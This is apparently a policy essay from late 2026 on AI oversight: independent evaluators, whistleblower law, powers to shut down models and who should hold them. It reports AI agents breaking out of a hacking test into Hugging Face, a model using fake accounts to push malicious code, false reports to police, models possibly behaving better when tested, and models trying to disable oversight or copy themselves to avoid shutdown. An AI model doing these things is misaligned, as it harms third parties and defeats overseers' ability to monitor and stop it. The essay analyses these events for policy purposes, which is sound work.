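The accord covers training as well as deployment, and it separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. That separation could have helped at OpenAI, where nobody checked how the on-call staff had handled the June alert. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. This suggests that auditors need to return to check fixes.

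The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that never appoints an auditor breaks no law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. No findings from the four layers go to the government or the public. They go no further than a committee of directors, whose job is to look after the company and who may be reluctant to delay a model it needs. The layers also don't specify what the auditor may see, how often audits take place or what counts as independent.

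An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the compliance framework the company wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows what the best rules are, but an auditor can't find a violation where the company has made no binding commitment.

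The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted in the accord that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. They disagree with some in the White House about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. A legislature could turn the four layers into a decent law with little redrafting by making them compulsory and adding a government agency that receives the auditor's findings and can act on them.

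### What employees could report

Staff sometimes know about a danger long before any auditor does. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If the people who gave those warnings had felt free to take them to a regulator, someone outside the company might have investigated before the attack.

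California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices AI agents leaving notes for one another may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but risky AI research is often legal.

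The think tank IFP wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections together with requirements that companies report incidents and explain how they manage the risks of automated research. The combination makes sense because an employee can more easily show that a company concealed an incident if the law defines which incidents it must report.

An official has to investigate an employee's report, because the employee may be wrong or have a grievance against a manager. The agency therefore needs staff who can tell a serious warning from a mistaken one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least has the means to follow up on a report. According to White, he recently sued OpenAI over claims that it failed to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing.

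A government can learn about problems inside an AI company from its employees, but only if they see the work. If AI agents propose the experiments, run them and summarise the results, fewer employees could notice that something is wrong. Evaluators with access to the raw records would then matter more.

### What METR could and couldn't see at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, as a security blog explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several other admissions, including that agents had run unmonitored with access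 to sensitive resources. Anthropic didn't have to disclose these problems, and a less open company with the same problems might look safer.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. They had agreed to do the review before the embedding arrangement and did not have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight.

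Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

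So METR could not rule out that a model had harmful tendencies that the tests had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR's reason for reassurance is also temporary. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the next model needs a new safety argument, and companies are producing more capable models quickly.

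METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 were similar. In March, it agreed with the company about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). No such evidence exists for a model that only the company's staff have used.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the models had become too capable for the available tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of only 16 staff. METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but probably would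 have disagreed based on the report alone.

The most thorough work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned in November that a warning might have been due almost four months earlier.

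METR's greater access did not give everyone else more evidence. The October review was unredacted, but the reviewers had seen rather little. METR had seen much more by the November review, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of the best evidence from readers. A government that relied on the published version would have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting only the company, but it could not check the redacted evidence itself.

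METR (2026) argues for reviewing a whole company at regular intervals instead of each model at release. Such reviews would also cover models a company only uses internally. METR tried a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, looking at the risks from agents used inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

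An evaluator who depends on a company has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic itself says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

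*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models, which is worth a lot of money. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, that was financed by a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

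Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with banking a malicious lie. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and told readers how much the company had redacted, which evaluators who wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. METR also disclosed that a member of its November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access in future.

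A law could deal with most of this by charging every frontier developer a fee and having a public agency choose the evaluators. The company would still pay, but it couldn't pick a lenient evaluator or get rid of a strict one. The law would also need to bar the company from hiring its evaluators for a period after each assignment, although that would make the job less attractive when evaluators are already scarce.

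### Secrets and scarce staff

Companies have real reasons for secrecy, since details of how a model works could help criminals and details of training could help competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the information was commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, full publication could speed up the race that many of these laws are meant to slow.

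But this argument is much weaker against telling a regulator than against telling the public. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records without publishing them, and the public accepts this because the supervisors can act on what they read. METR can read the records and the government can act, but nobody outside Anthropic can currently do both. Giving officials the unredacted evidence would fix this, though it would add one more place from which the evidence could leak. Having them read it on the company's premises and machines would reduce that risk.

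The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. The team that assessed Anthropic's research studied only one question, and giving each of the accord's six corporate signatories a team that size would take 15 people at any one time. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Even with that budget, the government might struggle to hire the people it needs, because Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend nearly five times as much on building up evaluation.

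There is also some doubt about what evaluators could establish, even if there were enough of them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science.

### When the model knows it is being tested

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models realising they were being evaluated, according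 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The disagreement matters because more testing solves only one of the two problems. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 42% chance that 43 runs will show no misbehaviour, but only a 3% chance that four times as many will show none. But if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a thousand clean runs are little evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

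A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so evaluators can read records of its ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of testing. Embedded evaluators can do this, but officials who receive a model 30 days before release generally cannot. Although a model may also detect that someone reads its records, this method lets evaluators examine the behaviour that matters.

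When a company knows that a figure can trigger a fine or a delay, it has a reason to measure that figure in the most flattering way. The figure might be the share of compute spent on research, the share of work done without human review, or the speed-up from AI. The company can do this without lying, because each of these figures depends on debatable definitions. Evaluators can make it harder by setting the definitions, choosing without notice which days and projects to examine, and calculating the figures from the raw records. All of this requires a right of access that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results.

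## Who could stop an AI system, and would it work?

If an evaluator with full access to a company's records finds that an AI system is dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop it. That can mean halting a training run, ending the model's use inside the company, blocking its release, or shutting it down once customers are using it. A company can do all of these to its own models, but as of 9 December 2026 a government can do much less.

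| | United States today | European Union today | What pending American bills would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | The company, or a court if someone sues | The company, since the AI Act exempts most research before a model reaches the market | California's emergency office could suspend training (AB 1) |
| Cut off internal use | The company, or a court | The company, though the Commission thinks the Act may cover some internal use | The same office could suspend use (AB 1) or limit it for models that automate AI research (SB 27) |
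| Block a release | The company, or a court | The Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market, but companies need no approval in advance | The same office could suspend a release (AB 1) |
| Shut down a model in use | The company, a court, or the Department of Commerce through export law | The Commission for general-purpose models, and national authorities for many other AI systems | Homeland Security could order a shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act), as could California's emergency office (AB 1) |

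### Improvised powers in America

No American law gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous AI model. The Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of his bill. Export law mainly governs which foreigners may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping a model that endangers people in the United States.

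A judge could order a company to stop, but lawsuits are slow. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

California nearly adopted a shutdown rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down both training and finished models, as a California State Assembly committee analysis explains. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed the following year, relies on disclosure instead. Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, now support new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

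### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917, would replace the improvised use of export law with an explicit power. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers only large commercial operators. It applies to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of compute, at American cloud prices, and offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

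The revenue test could leave a large gap. If "it" means one particular model, a model released in March 2027 would have had no revenue in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until 2028 at the earliest. By then the company might have replaced it. The sponsors probably meant a company's AI business as a whole, and the department could correct this because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

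Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to have the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down altogether. Lieu's announcement also lists throttling, or slowing a model down, as a requirement. Under the bill's text, the department would only have to consider requiring throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling a single ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

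The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A model causes such an incident if it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. It also causes one if it sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which is called a "loss-of-control scenario". Read literally, this last category is very broad, and might include a shopping agent that looks for a better deal than its owner asked for. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

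A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for disobeying the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

According to Lieu's announcement, the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face break-in. This is doubtful, because the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled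 environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not set that limit on "other structured testing", and it would still not cover an unreleased model.

The bill also never mentions training, so it would give officials reasonably clear power over models in use but very little over development. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu plans a separate bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. That bill would set federal standards that states could strengthen, so California should be able to go further.

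### Sacramento and Brussels

California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would cover all four kinds of stopping. Newsweek reports that it would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. Developers would also have to assess severe risks, including recursive self-improvement, before using a model internally. Under SB 27, introduced the same day, the office could delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

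In June, an official with an AB 1 order could have suspended OpenAI's hacking test, but an order under the federal bill probably would not have been enough, even after the break-in.

Some of the California proposals also cover what companies must prepare in advance. KTVU describes a package meant to "ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI". According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the Newsom administration's November recommendations combined a power to order an immediate shutdown with containment procedures that someone other than the company would verify. Such preparation matters because an official's order is not much use if the company has never worked out how to carry it out.

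Under Article 93 of the AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American bill's top penalty would take 75 days to reach that amount.

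A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission can find out about the largest models before their training ends. But this notice doesn't give it a clear power to stop the training.

Even withdrawing a model completely from the European market would not switch it off. The company could keep running it in California for American customers and its own staff, and an AI agent running there could still break into a server in Paris. The Commission's power works best against a company that wants European customers and has time to negotiate. The American bill is better suited to an emergency, since it would require the company to act as soon as practicable and to keep the model off during an appeal.

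### Noticing that something is wrong

A shutdown has five steps: someone detects a problem, someone decides to act, the company carries out the decision, someone confirms that it worked, and someone decides whether to restart the system. Most of the debate in Congress is about the decision to act, but that decision and the steps after it are pointless if no one detects the problem in time.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic could have ended the session in seconds without anyone's permission, but it took two months to detect and report the tip, and by then the session had presumably ended. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

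The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This partial stop was sensible, but it came about two months too late to prevent the Philadelphia incident.

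Shutting down an AI system faster makes almost no difference if people take far longer to notice the problem. If noticing takes 60 days and shutting down takes an hour, an instant shutdown would shorten the whole process by less than 0.1%, while noticing in one day would shorten it by 98%.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about this. Like SB 53, it gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so a company that took two months to notice one could report it two and a half months after it happened. SB 53's 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury also starts at discovery. Other developers could search their own records for the same problem if they heard about it quickly. But California's emergency office will send the legislature only a yearly anonymised report, starting in January 2027, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

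### From the decision to the restart

Once someone has noticed a problem, the person with the authority to act has to recognise it as an emergency. Bureau of AI objects that California's recommendations don't describe what evidence would count as an "emergency", and that the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three members of Congress outlined on 19 November, doesn't describe what would count as a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI suggests that companies write down observable triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and name a person and a deputy to decide. This is good advice for governments too. Such a trigger would have applied at OpenAI weeks before the break-in and left the on-call staff less room to dismiss the June alert.

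Carrying out a decision to stop a model takes several steps. A popular model runs as many copies on thousands of chips, often in several data centres and sometimes through other companies' cloud services. Staff have to stop every copy, block new requests, end the agents' sessions and cancel any passwords or access keys the agents hold. They also have to deal with whatever the agents have left running elsewhere. Switching off OpenAI's model, for example, would not have removed the code that its agents had put on Hugging Face's servers. A supporter of the bill notes in Lieu's announcement that some advanced models have tried in controlled tests to disable their oversight or copy themselves to avoid a shutdown. The shutdown method therefore has to work without the model's cooperation.

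A company finds out whether it can shut down an AI system by testing the shutdown. Bureau of AI recommends recording how long a shutdown takes and what else stops working, first in a discussion exercise and then, where feasible, in a live drill. The federal bill would require the ability to shut a system down but does not mention drills, and the standards it tells the department to publish would be voluntary.

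The bill is stronger on confirming compliance. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and tell the Secretary when it had finished. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, activity data, an inspection or another forensic review. An inspector can check fairly easily that the public service is off, but checking that no copy is still running on a research team's chips is much harder and would require someone who knows the company's systems, perhaps an embedded evaluator.

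The bill is weakest on restarting, because it has no rule on when an order ends or what a company must show to have it lifted. The 48 hours for asking the Secretary to reconsider would usually run out before the company had found the cause of the problem. The company would then depend on the Secretary's goodwill or on a court. A vague restart rule can also let a company resume before it understands the problem, as OpenAI did with its tests in July.

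The EU's procedure gives a company a way to avoid a formal measure. Before the Commission requests one, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, accept commitments to reduce the risk and make them binding. A shutdown law could similarly require the company to explain the cause of the problem and commit to a fix, which someone outside the company would test before the model runs again.

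### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model with millions of users could do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown, because the model may be part of a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks. This is a serious objection to a crude off switch, and the bill partly addresses it. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require companies to be able to move an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

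Falling back on an earlier version works only if that version doesn't have the same fault. If training taught both models to cheat, the older one is less capable without being any safer. Hospitals and banks should therefore have a fallback that doesn't rely on the same developer, or at least know how to work for a day without AI. Under the bill, they might not hear about a shutdown until the company had received the order.

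### The cost of a false alarm

Officials who can shut down a model may do so because of a false alarm. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs the company and its customers $50 million and, if the alarm is real, prevents an incident that would cost $1 billion. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the shutdown is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real.

Now suppose the company can also throttle the model, which costs $5 million but prevents only half the damage. Throttling is worthwhile once the chance of damage reaches 1%, and is better than switching the model off until the chance reaches 9%. So an official who can throttle a model should act earlier, and switch it off less often, than one who can only switch it off. This is a good reason to make the milder measures in the federal bill compulsory.

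*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could normalise the use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. A government could also threaten a shutdown to pressure a company it dislikes. The AI Kill Switch Act partly protects against this, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already happened, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues.

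But that protection would also stop the Secretary from ordering a shutdown over a 10% chance of disaster, which would be justified on the figures above. The Secretary could still act before any deaths or damage in some cases, because the bill covers incidents such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor. For other dangers, the government would have to rely on the company to act first. The SAFE AI Act's standard of "serious and immediate danger" would allow earlier action but leave more room for the abuse Frazier fears. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it would be a reasonable compromise, since it would limit the harm from a mistake without requiring officials to wait for a disaster.

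### Copies nobody can recall

A shutdown order affects only the copies of an AI system controlled by someone bound by the order. If thieves have copied a model's weights, they can keep running it after the company switches off its own service. If the company has published the weights, it can't get back the copies people have downloaded, and a "recall" under the AI Act would do little more than remove the official download page.

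In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu bases his case for urgency on unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which companies can still switch off because they keep the weights to themselves. The bill might also reach some open models, because a cloud company that hosted one and earned enough from it could be a covered company. Many users rely on such hosts because large models need a lot of expensive chips. But someone with enough chips of their own would not need a host, and a developer that only published the weights might not be covered. The department would have to consider how companies release weights when it updated the definitions.

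A model with open weights can be reliably stopped only before its release. The federal government can't order a company to hold back a release today, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't change that. California could do so under AB 1, if its officials learned of the danger before the company published the weights.

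## Which people should hold the control?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost any government or AI company could sign such a pact, because each could take "humans" to mean itself. A human makes the decision if California's officials order a company to hold back a dangerous model, but also if no law allows such an order and the company's chief executive decides to release the model.

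### Five candidates

An AI company's own staff know the most about its models and can act fastest. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when no federal agency knew anything was wrong. Amodei argues that a careful company can also lead its competitors to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

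But staff and directors also gain the most from going ahead. OpenAI's founders tried to deal with this by putting a nonprofit in charge. Sam Altman said in 2017 that they wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Many employees doubt that companies can restrain themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

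A national regulator can apply the same rule to every company in the country, whereas a company can't impose rules on its competitors. The regulator can also read secrets that rivals would never show one another. But it may end up serving the industry it regulates, or the president who appoints its head.

State governments have the advantage that they have already acted. In 2025, California passed SB 53 and New York passed its RAISE Act. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. One state can try a rule and others can improve on it, as New York did with California's. However, California has only about a ninth of the American population, and people in other states can't vote for its legislators. The legislators who wrote the three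 state laws don't think legislation is fast enough. After the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, they asked the companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement to pace development while governments caught up.

Congress represents the whole country and voters can remove its members, so it has a better claim than any agency or company to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for benefits such as faster medical research. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the limits on superintelligence should be set democratically, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* recounts. But Congress is slow. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive",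 because the people have an impulse and the government responds. That works when problems grow slowly enough for voters to notice. If a runaway loop began, legislators might respond too late to have any choice left.

An international body could represent the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States and make it harder for companies to move their research to a country with weaker rules. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. But the United States and China would both have to admit inspectors, and either could later expel them. The body would also be further from voters than any of the other candidates.

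These candidates can share the work, and SB 27 already divides it between a legislature, a state office and independent evaluators. The most important question is then whose decision stands when they disagree. A sensible rule would let company staff stop a model without anyone's permission, but not restart one that a regulator had stopped.

### Rules designed by the industry

*Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. People also use the phrase for rules that big companies promote because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Critics have accused Amodei of both because he runs a leading AI company and has proposed rules for the whole industry.

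Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that the plan in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require competitors to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

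Karpf's best argument is that embedded evaluators need government power behind them. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply to work there, and if their pay matched Anthropic's, the money would probably come from funders who have invested in the company. Karpf would rather have the government use its own powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission chair, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

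Events since September have weakened part of this case. In November Amodei asked for his proposals to become law, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A law would add the compulsion that Karpf found missing. California's AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators to large developers, according to Newsweek, so a company could not pick a friendly one. The difference in pay would remain unless the law also funded higher salaries.

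Karpf thinks the government should be tougher on AI companies, but David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the rules proposed in the November outline would hurt the smaller ones. He called the outline obvious "regulatory capture", made up of "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and wrote that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

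Sacks has a point about fixed costs. A $50 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year, and 10% of the revenue of one that earned $500 million. But legislators can exempt small companies, as they did in SB 53 and as SB 27 would. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and exemptions could leave those models uncovered.

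The charge of regulatory capture is weak against a waiting period, because a wait causes the longest delay for the company whose new model speeds up research the most. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose one. Some of Anthropic's rivals also want legislation. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has published a white paper recommending legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models. Rules that several competitors support may still be bad for the public, but they are less likely to be a trick by one of them.

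### A government that abuses the power

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain. According to Dispatches' opinion essay *AI and Its Discontents*, they banned the company, and any business that used its products, from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. An elected president and his defense secretary were punishing a private company for insisting on human control over lethal force.

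The government could fairly reply that an elected president, not a software supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. That is a good reason to buy from another company, and OpenAI quickly offered its services, but it does not justify punishing Anthropic's other customers.

An official with power over training and release could damage a company far more than by cancelling its contracts. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an official to order a model switched off only after an incident, and refusing a contract would not count as an incident. But the Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. The company would then have to keep its model switched off during the appeal.

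Caps and waiting periods apply to every large developer alike, which makes it harder for an official to use them against a company he dislikes. For the same reason, they do not let an official treat a more dangerous model more strictly. Where a law lets an official decide how strictly to treat a model, it could require published reasons, the agreement of a second body that the president does not control, and a judge's review within days.

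Keeping the government out would leave the same power with the companies. Ball worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion each. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in "a few companies, governments, or individuals". In August 2026 Altman said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). That is hard to disagree with, but his company still decides for itself when to train its next model.

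### Washington against the states

Congress can override state laws, and the Great American AI Act would do so for the development of AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Nobody had formally introduced the draft in Congress when California's legislators introduced their bills on 7 December.

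For three years after becoming law, the Act would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, according to *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, it would protect whistleblowers, allow civil penalties against companies, and require developers of frontier models to report on their models' risks and submit to outside audits.

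States could presumably still regulate how banks and employers use AI, while the federal government would decide how companies build it. This division makes some sense, because a model trained in California can harm people in Texas, and a company can't train the same model in fifty different ways. But the division is unclear when a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its successor. California could argue that SB 27's waiting period regulates the use of a model, and the company could reply that this use is part of development. The company would probably win, because the purpose of the wait is to slow development.

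Congresswoman Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warns against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". This objection is stronger for rules on loans and hiring than for rules on frontier models, because thousands of businesses would have to follow every state's version. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they have large legal departments. So far only three states have passed the main safety laws, and if those laws are similar, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest.

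Timing is a bigger problem. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, the override would last until mid-2030. Some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027, so states would lose the power to limit it just when they might need to. If the federal duties proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group already thinks the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In the same month, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

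The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Congress could satisfy some critics by setting a minimum standard and letting states add to it, as Congressman Ted Lieu plans to do in a separate bill. It could also let state rules stand until a federal rule on the same subject took effect.

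### The argument from China

Houchin also says that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". As an argument against limits on AI development, this needs at least five premises:

1. The first country to build much more capable AI will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. China is close enough behind to get there first if American companies slow down.
3. The proposed rules would slow American companies enough to make the difference.
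4. China would not accept similar limits.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of building AI without the rules.

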